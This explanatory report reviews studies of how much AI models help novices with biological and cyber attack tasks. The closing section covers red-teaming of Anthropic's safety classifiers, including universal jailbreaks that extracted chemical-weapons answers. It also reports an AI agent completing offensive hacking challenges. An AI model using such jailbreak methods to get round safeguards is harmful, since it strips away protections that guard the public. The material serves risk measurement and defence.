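An uplift study works much like a drug trial. Researchers recruit people who resemble the attacker in a threat model, such as novices, and randomly assign them to a group with AI models or a control group with only the internet and similar sources. Everyone does the same task, and the researchers compare the two groups' scores.

Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already be more skilled or more motivated. Graders should not know which group an answer came from, since graders impressed by AI may score its users' work more generously. An answer key prevents this bias on multiple-choice questions. Participants always know whether they have a chatbot, and those without one may try less hard. They may also cheat, or use AI by accident, now that search engines put AI summaries above search results.

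Researchers can assign each person to one condition, or have everyone work in both conditions on different questions. The second design needs fewer people because it compares each person with themselves. But someone who learns a fact from a model on Monday may use it on Tuesday, when they are supposed to be in the control condition.

### The planning studies of 2024 and 2025

In the earliest studies, people planned attacks on paper. In a study published in 2024, the RAND Corporation had 15 teams plan biological attacks. Vaccaro and colleagues, who collected the public results, calculate that plans made with a language model scored 0.94 times as high for viability as those made without one. The same year, OpenAI gave research tasks related to creating a biological threat to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Those with a language model scored 1.15 times as high as those without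 one. Neither difference was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone could easily have produced it.

Anthropic reported higher ratios in 2025. People drafting plans to acquire biological weapons scored 2.1 times as high with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as without it. In a second trial, the ratio was 2.5 for Claude Opus 4 but 1.5 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the trials were comparable, the drop from 2.1 to 1.5 for the same model suggests a lot of noise. Vaccaro and colleagues list no sample sizes for either trial, but another Anthropic trial that year had just eight people per condition.

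Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that these trials, though small, contributed to Anthropic's choice of stricter protections for Claude Opus 4.

The 2024 studies used much weaker models than today's, so their results are mostly out of date. Anthropic has since tested biologists with doctorates who used its Mythos and Opus models. Hindustan Times reports that they worked much faster than colleagues with only the internet and wrote better protocols for complex virology experiments. But every protocol contained critical errors that would have made the experiment fail. A plan that scores twice as high therefore doesn't double p, because p is close to zero for both plans if each contains a fatal mistake that nobody notices in time.

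### Novices on eight biology tests

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI and at SecureBio, ran a much broader study, with 57 novices and eight sets of tasks. Participants could use several models at once, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with Claude Opus 4 added halfway through.

The study had two cohorts. Ten people with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. They alternated between working with and without models, so their assignment was not random. The other 47 participants had studied science or engineering and could program in Python. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to one condition and usually to a single coding task.

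| Test | Content | Tasks used | Time limit per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting virology experiments | 60 | 1.5 hours |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical problems in work with human pathogens | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Common laboratory methods | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| LAB-Bench | Research skills, such as reading figures and DNA sequences | 28 | 1.5 hours |
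| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 18 | 4 hours |
| World Class Biology | Specialised research questions with written answers | 20 | 6 hours |
| ABC-Bench | The three agentic tasks described above | 3 | 5 hours |
| Long-Form Virology | A design task in several parts | 1 | 13 hours |

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). However, statistically adjusted accuracy was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, which is nearer to 3.5 times. The 4.16 seems to be an odds ratio, which compares right answers per wrong answer in each group. The effect is large by either measure, and the lower end of the interval is well above 1.

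On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with models. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, their score rose from 10.4% to 41.3%. The biggest difference was on the DNA design task in ABC-Bench, where the average score rose from 0.167 to 0.778. On the screening task, everyone in both groups scored zero.

Long-Form Virology was the one test on which models didn't help. The control group averaged 0.582 and the group with models 0.534, too small a difference to mean much. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect that finding it was the main thing a model could have helped with. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is hard to interpret. If their guess is right, models help novices find the right source, and help less when novices already have it.

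#### Whether the novices really beat the experts

The novices with models outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On the VCT, the novices scored 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question while the novices had up to 90, so experts with the same amount of time might have done much better.

The VCT lead is also statistically weak. The study had two participants per question, presumably one with models and one without, so the 27.7% would be based on only about 60 answers, and the true figure could be anywhere from about 17% to 40%. It is much safer to conclude that models helped the novices a great deal than that they turned novices into experts.

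The novices also trusted their answers too much. When they said they were 100% confident, people with models scored about 45% on average and people without models about 35%, so the models improved users' judgement somewhat. Still, someone on a real project who feels certain but is wrong more than half the time will waste a lot of materials and often not know which step to repeat.

#### What participants reported about safeguards

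Zhang and colleagues write that 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty in overcoming safeguards. They conclude that current safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use, but the evidence for this is weaker than it appears.

The researchers asked participants for general comments after each task, including anything frustrating about the models, and then coded the text for signs of trouble. They didn't ask directly how hard it was to get past refusals, so a person who rephrased a question once and didn't think it worth mentioning would count as having had no difficulty. By the same coding, about a quarter of those with models mentioned a refusal. The percentages fit a total of 77 rather than 57, so they probably don't count each person once.

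The VCT also leaves out overtly hazardous material, so a model has less reason to refuse. Long-Form Virology is closer to a dangerous project, and when the researchers gave it to four models without human help, two refused most or all of the prompts. Some participants had also worked as testers of language models before, which most novices have not. The 89.6% shows that refusals in mid-2025 seldom hindered paid testers answering exam questions, but it can't be used as the value of g in a weapons project.

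### Why people scored lower than the models they used

The novices scored 28% on the VCT, less than half of what the best models now score alone. If they had pasted each question into a strong model and copied its answer, they should have scored much higher.

Part of the gap comes from comparing models from different years. The model that scored 61% is from late 2026, while the novices used models from the first half of 2025. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) found that o3 scored about twice as high as expert virologists on the questions without images. If the experts scored around 22% on those, o3 scored around 44%. Using o3's score would cut the gap from 33 percentage points to about 16, although the novices may have answered different questions.

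The remaining gap is probably real, because it also appears on tests where Zhang and colleagues measured people and models in the same study. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 25.3% and a model alone scored 49.2%. On LAB-Bench, they scored 42.2% and 60.5%, respectively.

Some of it may come from the choice of model. Novices have to choose a model before they know which will do best, while researchers can identify the best one afterwards. The participants spread their messages over many models and sent only a third of them to the most popular, Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, they scored about the same as the average model (41.3% against 41.1%).

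People also overruled the models or couldn't decide between them. About 83% tried to verify a model's answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. One participant got contradictory answers from Claude and Gemini about a laboratory step and had to look elsewhere to settle it. Checking is usually sensible, but novices have little knowledge to check answers against. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better. This is only a correlation, and people may defer more on questions where the model is obviously right.

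Others may have left out information when they asked the model for help. One participant in the molecular biology test described asking the model to explain a procedure and then comparing the explanation with the answer choices. The researchers gave the models the complete question, including the choices. Testing a third group of novices, told to paste in the whole question and submit the model's answer, would show how much of the gap was due to these omissions.

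On Humanity's Last Exam, people using models scored 27.8%, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. This could mean that people and models do better together on open-ended questions, as the researchers suggest. But some of the questions were online in full, and a few participants found them. Participants could also search the web, which the models in this comparison apparently could not.

The gap between models' scores and those of people using them is less reassuring if it is temporary. It comes mostly from how people used chatbots in 2025, and they can learn to paste in the whole question. On an exam, they can close the gap by copying the model's answer. In a laboratory, they must still describe what happened and carry out the advice, so they could fail in many ways even if the model had a perfect exam score. A later trial in which novices did physical laboratory work found no significant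 uplift.

### Hacking with a chatbot, and then with an agent

Cyberattacks suit computer-based tests better, because real ones are also carried out on a computer. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that the UK AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to run. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three chains of attack on practice systems. Half could use AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants ranged from novices to people with technical skills, some with a background in cybersecurity.

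Most estimates of uplift for completing a whole attack were not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder attack chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants.

An 18-point rise would matter if it were real, but a trial of this size can't settle whether it is. In an invented example with 40 novices in each group and a completion rate that rises from 20% to 38%, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −2 to +38 points, so the data would be compatible with no effect or a very large one. Results on the harder chains are even less informative about uplift, because when nearly everyone in both groups fails, the study can't detect help that brought people closer to success but not all the way.

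The novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think that AI gave them some basic skills and the motivation to carry on, rather than a boost at every stage. This matters for N as well as p, because a person who gets through the first hour is more likely to make a serious attempt.

Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants did so 1.4 times as fast, but neither difference was statistically significant. Both figures also cover only people who finished. If AI helped some weaker participants finish, the finishers with AI are no longer comparable to those without it, despite random assignment. Safeguards also had some effect. Half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of these had to follow up three or more times.

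RAND's researchers then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can run commands on a computer by itself. It used the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and the researchers stepped in only when a process got stuck. In the trial, people with some cybersecurity background had failed at the harder chains with eight hours and a chatbot.

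Nobody in the follow-up was a novice, so the claim that any novice could do this is an inference, though a fairly safe one. At one point an agent also used progress that a different model had made earlier on the same system. The targets had no active defenders, whereas real organisations may notice an intruder and respond. Sperisen and colleagues accept that such a test leaves out the help that AI gives defenders. The results therefore support a high p against neglected systems with known weaknesses, but they tell us much less about well-defended ones.

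The two studies also bear on the gap between people and models. In the trial, people had to understand the model's suggestions and carry them out, and most failed. Once the model could carry out the steps itself, that obstacle nearly disappeared. The change matters less in biology, where agents can do the design work but a person still has to handle the cells.

### Should uplift studies be standard?

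Vaccaro and colleagues argue that developers should measure uplift as routinely as they report benchmark scores. OpenAI has promised to track whether its models provide "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, and Anthropic has promised to track whether its models "significantly help" people with weapons. Both promises concern uplift, so a benchmark of the model alone can't show whether the companies are keeping them. Outsiders also can't compare the companies' own studies, which differ in tasks, scoring and reporting. Four of the nine evaluations that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed did not include an uplift figure, and only OpenAI's 2024 study was published with its data.

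They also want safety studies to guard more carefully against missing a real danger than against false alarms, the reverse of usual scientific practice, because a missed danger is worse. Studies should therefore be large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would cause concern. If a study finds no significant difference, researchers should test whether any effect is small enough to be harmless, because a lack of significance doesn't prove safety.

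This is good advice, but following it can require many participants. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a fivefold increase as an example of an effect worth detecting. By the usual formula, a study needs about 28 people per group to detect a rise from 10% to 50% with that reliability, and about 470 per group for a rise from 1% to 5%. For the most serious attacks, rare successes are what matters. Detecting a doubling, which could matter a great deal if the harm is large enough, would take still more people.

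Zhang and colleagues paid their programmers $50 an hour. At that rate, having 15 people work the full 13 hours on Long-Form Virology would cost nearly $10,000 in wages alone. That would cover only one task, and 15 people are far too few to detect modest effects. RAND's test of agents cost less than $20 in computing. A developer that releases a model every few weeks will be tempted to run only the cheaper kind of test.

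Researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use harmless proxy tasks and hope that performance on them predicts performance on the dangerous task. Vaccaro and colleagues propose scoring tasks on features such as complexity and required expertise, and trusting a proxy only if it predicts results on similar tasks. But confirming that a proxy predicts uplift on a dangerous task would require measuring uplift on that task. The minimum correlation they suggest, 0.25, is also very low, since it would leave about 94% of the variation in real uplift unexplained.

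The participants also differ from real attackers. Most of those who did Zhang and colleagues' written tasks were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for right answers. A real attacker might work for months, buy better tools and recruit a friend. But many people who want to do harm are impatient or disorganised, and a paid participant who turns up every day and follows instructions may do better than them. It isn't obvious whether these differences make the tests overestimate or underestimate the risk, so researchers can't correct for them with a simple safety margin.

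Then there is the delay. In the six months that one research group took to publish its laboratory trial, four frontier models with better biological abilities came out, as Hindustan Times notes. Vaccaro and colleagues propose to bridge such delays by forecasting. Researchers would fit an equation of the form

U = β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

where U is the uplift ratio, each B is a model's score on some benchmark, and each β is a weight estimated from past uplift studies. A developer could then enter a new model's benchmark scores and run a trial with people only if the predicted uplift was too high.

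There is very little data to fit such an equation to. The nine evaluations in the review yield nine uplift ratios, from four kinds of task. An equation based on people using chatbots would also have missed what happened when agents began to do the work, because how people use models changed, not just how much the models know.

Until better forecasts exist, it makes sense to treat old results differently depending on what they found. If a 2025 model greatly helped novices with a task, a stronger model without safeguards will probably help at least as much, so the old figure is still a rough lower limit. A finding of little or no uplift goes out of date much sooner. RAND published its trial on 28 May 2026, but the agents that solved its challenges were already on public sale in April.

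## Laboratory trials with novices

A biological attacker eventually has to handle living material, so a good plan raises the chance of success, p, only if the person can carry it out. The most direct way to test whether novices can do this is to watch them try, some with AI models and some without. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that earlier public studies of hands-on work were rare and either short or very small, with ten participants or fewer. (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) Their own trial had 153 participants and lasted eight weeks. Active Site, a research non-profit, ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025 and published the results in February 2026.

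### How the trial worked

The participants had at most two weeks of practice in the trial's main laboratory techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects, so they knew some science despite having little laboratory experience. They were probably also brighter than average, since the 127 who took a nonverbal reasoning test had a mean score of about 115, against a general average of 100.

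Everyone first got four hours of training in how to use language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to work with the internet and AI models, and 76 to work with the internet alone. The first group could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and got newer ones as the companies released them. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured the help they could give rather than the help an ordinary customer could get past the safeguards. The researchers blocked all known AI tools for the control group, including the AI summaries in search engines.

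Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks. Three core tasks together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The other two were measuring small volumes of liquid, as a warm-up, and measuring RNA, a molecule related to DNA.

The laboratory was fully equipped, but the instructions stated only the goal of each task. Participants had to find a method themselves, choose materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from.

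Researchers have legal as well as ethical reasons to use harmless substitutes. Hindustan Times notes that making parts of a biological weapon to demonstrate uplift would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention.

### What the novices managed

The researchers' preregistered main outcome was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so, as did five of the 76 without them.

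| Task | Internet only | Internet and models | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

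The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest, where a gap this large in that group's favour would arise by chance about 6% of the time if models made no difference. The group with models also succeeded about six days earlier on average and needed fewer attempts.

Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the gap in cell culture was wider (80% against 63%) and statistically significant. This is decent but inconclusive evidence that models helped with cell culture. Leaving out people who dropped out can make the groups less comparable, since some may have quit because of how the work was going. The researchers also tested five tasks without adjusting for the number of tests. If models had no effect on any task, five independent tests would still produce at least one significant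 result about 23% of the time.

### How large an effect the trial could have missed

A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size, and it is low when few people succeed in either group. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the group with models to complete the core tasks. About 75 people per group would have been enough to detect a gap that wide. Biologists and experienced forecasters, whom they surveyed separately, predicted 12% and 27%. Only nine people in the whole trial completed the core tasks.

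A standard formula gives a rough idea of what the trial could still detect. If p₁ and p₂ are the true completion rates without and with models, the number of people needed in each group is about

n = 6.2 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The factor 6.2 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect with the test the researchers planned, a one-sided test for improvement with a 5% risk of a false positive. With p₁ = 6.6% and p₂ = 20%, n is about 76, almost the size of the groups, so the trial could reliably detect a tripling of the completion rate. Because so few people finished, the researchers used a stricter test, and the effect would have to be slightly larger to be detected as reliably. With five successes in the control group, at least 13 of the 77 people with models would have had to finish for the difference to be significant.

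The trial would probably have missed a smaller effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would raise the rate to about 17%. By the formula above, detecting a doubling of the completion rate would take about 250 people per group, and detecting a 40% increase would take more than 1,000.

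The results therefore make a very large effect unlikely, but they don't show that the models were useless. The confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from about a quarter of the control group's completion rate to about two and a half times that rate. The fivefold increase that Vaccaro and colleagues gave as an example of an effect worth detecting is well above this range. A 2.5-fold increase is within it and could matter a great deal if a successful attack would kill thousands of people.

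The interval also applies only to projects at which several percent of novices succeed without AI. Suppose one novice in 10,000 could complete a much harder project without AI, and one in 1,000 could with it. AI would increase the success rate tenfold, but a trial with 153 people would almost certainly record no successes in either group.

### Combining the tasks

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model. A Bayesian analysis starts with a rough range of plausible effects and updates it with the data to give a probability for each possible effect. If the model and its starting assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true effect lies in the 95% credible interval. A 95% confidence interval instead means that if researchers repeated a trial many times and calculated the interval each time, about 95% of the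 intervals would contain the true effect.

The researchers estimate that people with models were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The same analysis gives an 85.5% probability that models help at all. For the three core tasks together, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* uses this interval, slightly rounded, as the best estimate of uplift for the average novice.

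This analysis deserves less weight than the comparison of four people with five, because the researchers designed it after the trial. There are many ways to combine five tasks, and someone who has seen the data can unintentionally choose one that makes the result look stronger. The researchers chose among four models using a statistical test of how well each would predict new data, and the other three gave similar overall estimates. This makes the result more credible, though still less reliable than a prediction made in advance.

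The estimate also assumes the tasks are similar enough that results on one are informative about the others. Few people managed to measure RNA or make the virus, so the analysis also uses results from the easier tasks. If models help people grow cells but mislead them about DNA, an average of 1.42 is a poor estimate of the effect on either task.

Applying the 1.42 to a whole project would also be wrong. If the chance of success rose 1.42-fold on each of three independent tasks, the chance of completing all three would rise almost threefold. But the estimate for the three core tasks together is only 1.32, so there is no sign of such compounding in the trial.

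#### Getting further without finishing

Hong and colleagues also divided the four main tasks into smaller steps and counted how many people reached each one. The group with models was ahead at 21 of 22 steps. For each task, the researchers estimate an 81% to 96% probability that models helped people get further.

The count of 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it seems. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so a group that starts more tasks will be ahead at many steps. The first step in each task was also only a participant's own report of having started. The researchers had chosen one intermediate milestone per task in advance. The group with models was ahead on three of these milestones and level on the fourth, but no difference was significant.

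Still, models plausibly helped people get started. In the DNA task, participants with models requested materials sooner than the control group, though they were no more likely to request the right ones. An easier start, like the early gains in RAND's hacking trial, could raise N even if most of the extra attempts failed.

### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

Many people took the trial as evidence that written advice can't replace practice. Researchers from SecureBio and RAND then reviewed the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) focuses on a part of the DNA task that requires no manual skill. Participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and a suitable method for joining them. With enough information, a good model should be able to work out both.

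In the original analysis, 60 of the 77 people with models requested materials, and 56 of those requested the right ones, but only 12 went on to complete the task. Some of those who failed may have had a flawed plan rather than trouble carrying out a sound one, because many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, including wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore checked which pieces each person used in their last attempt.

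| Furthest point reached in the DNA task | Original coding | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 | 17 |
| Chose the wrong DNA | 4 | 27 |
| Chose the right DNA but the wrong method | not counted separately | 4 |
| Chose correctly but failed in the laboratory | 44 | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |

Only 33 people used the right DNA, and 29 of them also used the right method. The 31 people who did not use both could not have succeeded, however skilled they were. Of the 29 with a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded, compared with 21% of the 56 people in the original analysis.

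This places much of the failure in the planning rather than the laboratory work. The counts alone don't prove that the models were to blame, because they record only what participants did. A participant might have ignored good advice or failed to give the model the information it needed. But Rodriguez and colleagues found from the conversations that the models often gave incorrect advice. Joe Torres, who co-led the original trial, similarly told Hindustan Times that models quickly produced plausible but wrong answers.

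The counts also cover only people who had models. In the control group, which had no AI, only 14 of 76 people completed the DNA task. Bad advice may explain why the models didn't help, but the task was clearly hard without them too.

#### What better advice would change

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. The newer models also handle badly written prompts much better than the mid-2025 models did, which could matter just as much because novices often don't know which details to include. The researchers therefore suggest that future trials with more advanced models could find greater uplift.

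That prediction is reasonable, but nobody has yet measured such an effect. Suppose a newer model had given all 31 people with unworkable plans the right DNA and method. If they had then succeeded as often as the other 29, about 25 of the 77 (32%) would have completed the task instead of 12. In the control group, 18% completed it.

But the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful or better at laboratory work. If only 10% of the other 31 had succeeded with a correct plan, the total would have risen to about 15 people, or 19%, almost the same as in the control group. So the 41% is best treated as an optimistic guess about how the rest would have done.

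Even in the optimistic case, the main result might not have changed. If twice as many people had assembled the DNA and the other tasks had gone as before, perhaps eight people (10%) instead of four would have completed all three tasks. That would be a moderate improvement over the control group's 6.6%, but a trial of this size would have only about a one in five chance of detecting it.

The blog post *Five things (July 2, 2026)* summarises a separate RAND test in which Lee and colleagues asked models to name the right biological software for a given purpose. Many scored around 80%, but their accuracy fell when the same question came up within a realistic piece of research. A model that answers a question correctly in isolation may therefore do worse when a novice raises it halfway through a long project.

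### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by doing and can't easily put into words, such as recognising unhealthy cells by sight. How much it matters for misuse risk is disputed. If it is the main barrier, even a perfect chatbot will help novices only a little, but if the main barrier is wrong or missing information, uplift should grow as models improve.

Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that producing a virus takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping. According to the article, working out why a delicate experiment failed is an essential skill that people can't learn from a textbook alone. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who collected oral histories of Cold War weapons programmes, says that people who need a model's help won't know when its advice is bad.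 If she is right, better models would help less than their exam scores suggest, because even rare mistakes could stop a novice who can't spot them.

The trial offers considerable support for this view. Models that had beaten experts on written tests did not significantly raise completion rates, and people who used them more did no better at cell culture. Participants with models lost confidence in them between the second and eighth weeks, while the control group became more convinced that AI would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because a video can show what a movement or a healthy cell looks like. Of the 29 people who had a workable plan for the DNA task, 17 still failed.

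However, some of the same evidence suggests that laboratory technique is less tacit than the term implies, because people may be able to learn it from free videos. Cell culture requires clean technique and the ability to recognize healthy cells, which people traditionally learn from an experienced colleague. Yet 55% of the control group managed it with no teacher and no AI. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, argues against dismissing the fact that some novices completed the core tasks. Five of the nine who did so had internet access but no AI.

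The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports stronger effects. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the institute found that models make non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as with the internet alone. It also found that novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that models are much better than experts with doctorates at helping to troubleshoot experiments.

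These findings conflict less with Active Site's than they seem to. The fivefold effect is for writing a protocol, not carrying it out. Transformer reports no control group for the finding that novices can succeed with a model, and some novices in Active Site's trial also succeeded at hard tasks without AI. The troubleshooting result is harder to reconcile with the idea that tacit knowledge is the main barrier, because troubleshooting is the skill that textbooks supposedly can't teach.

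The evidence suggests that hands-on skill is an obstacle, but one that many students can partly overcome in a few weeks. It doesn't show how much of the remaining failure good advice could prevent. A future trial could test this by adding a third group with complete, correct instructions from an expert. If this group did no better than people with only the internet, a lack of written advice would not explain novices' failures. If it did far better, the failures of 2025 would look more like a problem with the models, which companies can fix.

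### Trials and the models they test

No wet-lab trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been published. Hindustan Times reported in May that Active Site was planning to publish a follow-up later in 2026. Torres said newer models seemed less likely than those in the trial to invent plausible but wrong DNA sequences, which fits what Rodriguez and colleagues found.

Newer models still make serious mistakes elsewhere. In one of Anthropic's tests, biology experts used its Mythos model to plan a catastrophic biological attack. Even the best plans had flaws, and one evaluator said the model had suggested steps that would guarantee failure. Anthropic's models also tended to elaborate on experts' unworkable ideas instead of advising against them. A novice would be even less likely than an expert to notice these problems.

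The trial also covered only part of what an attack requires. Active Site provided the laboratory and materials, participants did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project, and the virus was easier to make than influenza. Hindustan Times adds that no public experiment has shown whether AI can help people make a real pathogen, and no study has assessed whether it could help them sustain production long enough to make a weapon. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads its research on AI and biotechnology, says researchers have to rely on "snapshots" because the risk of a whole attack is so hard to test.

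Some of these gaps make the trial overstate the risk, since a real attacker would face extra obstacles, while others make it understate the risk, since a real attacker might have more than 156 hours and a trained partner. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think-tank, thinks that people with advanced biology degrees may benefit more than novices. Torres says there is still little good data on whether models give the most help to experienced biologists or to people who are very good at using AI.

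A follow-up would be much more informative if more people in both groups finished. Hong and colleagues suggest giving participants more time or running larger pilot studies to set realistic expectations. For example, if extra weeks raised the control group's completion rate to 30%, a trial with 77 people per group could reliably detect an increase to about 50%. At the 2025 completion rate, a trial of that size would probably miss even a doubling.

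## Red-teaming of the safeguards on deployed models

Users of a commercial product often have to get past safety classifiers, which Active Site's novices did not. The chance that an attacker gets past them, g, depends on the attacker's skill and on how long they keep trying. Developers and governments use expert red-teaming to find out how much skill and time this takes.

Red-teamers adapt their attacks to the system's responses, whereas a benchmark uses a fixed set. They drop what fails, refine what nearly works and continue for hours or weeks. They can attack the whole product, including the trained refusals, the classifiers and the software that connects them. They report how much effort an attack took and how many dangerous questions it got the model to answer, rather than a percentage.

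The two methods can give very different impressions of similar safeguards. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic then invited the public to attack classifiers of the same generation. Within a week, one participant had a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight test questions, so for that person g was close to 100% on those questions, not 4.4%.

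### Why testers look for universal jailbreaks

Most of the public exercises ask testers for a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly all requests in a domain. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025), the research paper on the same system, argues that a novice needs three things from a model: reliable answers, because a novice can't check them; help with nearly every question on which the novice is stuck; and detailed, specific answers. A good universal jailbreak provides all three, in effect turning the product into a version of itself without safeguards.

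A universal jailbreak also saves an attacker a lot of work. Suppose a project raises 20 dangerous questions, and getting past the safeguards takes five hours each time. The attacker then needs 100 hours, and every round of blocked requests gives the developer another chance to notice the account. A universal jailbreak cuts the time to five hours, or a few minutes if somebody else has already posted the method online.

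Sharma and colleagues illustrate the difference with a multi-step project. Based on their most successful tester's results, they assume a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and partial information otherwise. If a ten-step project required a detailed answer every time, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. They call their probability model illustrative, and it probably overstates the safeguards' strength, since a real attacker can retry a failed question or switch to another jailbreak.

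Testing for universal jailbreaks also measures the risk from some attackers better than others. A trained microbiologist may need help with only one or two steps, so a jailbreak that works on a single question could be enough. In Anthropic's first large test, more than 30 reports contained a substantive answer to the easiest question, while only four did for the hardest. A microbiologist who needed only the easiest question answered could therefore have got that answer, even though nobody found a universal jailbreak.

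### Anthropic's bounties

Anthropic tested prototype classifiers guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 of those invited took an active part. They tried to get the guarded model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for up to $15,000 per report. A model compared each answer with what an unsafeguarded variant would provide, and an answer passed if it earned at least half the variant's score for detail.

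The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. Nine reports had passing answers to more than six of the ten questions, but none had passing answers to all ten. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unsafeguarded variant gave, no report had passing answers to more than five.

However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. No company could sell such a product, so the result shows only that strong protection was possible with a very high refusal rate on ordinary requests.

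The public demo followed from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 exchanges and about 3,700 hours of work. For the first five days, no one got through all eight questions. Then four people did, one of them with a jailbreak that Anthropic judged universal and another with one it called borderline. The four received $55,000 in total.

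According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, that generation of classifiers raised refusals of harmless requests by only 0.38 percentage points. However, this commercially usable version was broken in the demo, whereas the prototype, which was not commercially usable, had withstood red-teaming. The looser settings are a plausible reason for the difference, but the demo also used different questions and gave participants immediate feedback from a grader on whether an answer had passed.

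Anthropic has since rebuilt the classifiers several times. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions. Testers tried to break each one using eight questions, with top payments of $25,000 to $35,000. The table adds the two earlier tests and one from June 2026, which the cybersecurity news site SecurityWeek reported at the launch of Claude Fable 5.

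| Safeguards tested | Model protected | Effort | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 4,720 hours | 0 |
| Public demo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 3,700 hours | 1 |
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 695,000 queries | 4 |
| One classifier that reads requests and answers together | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 queries | 1 |
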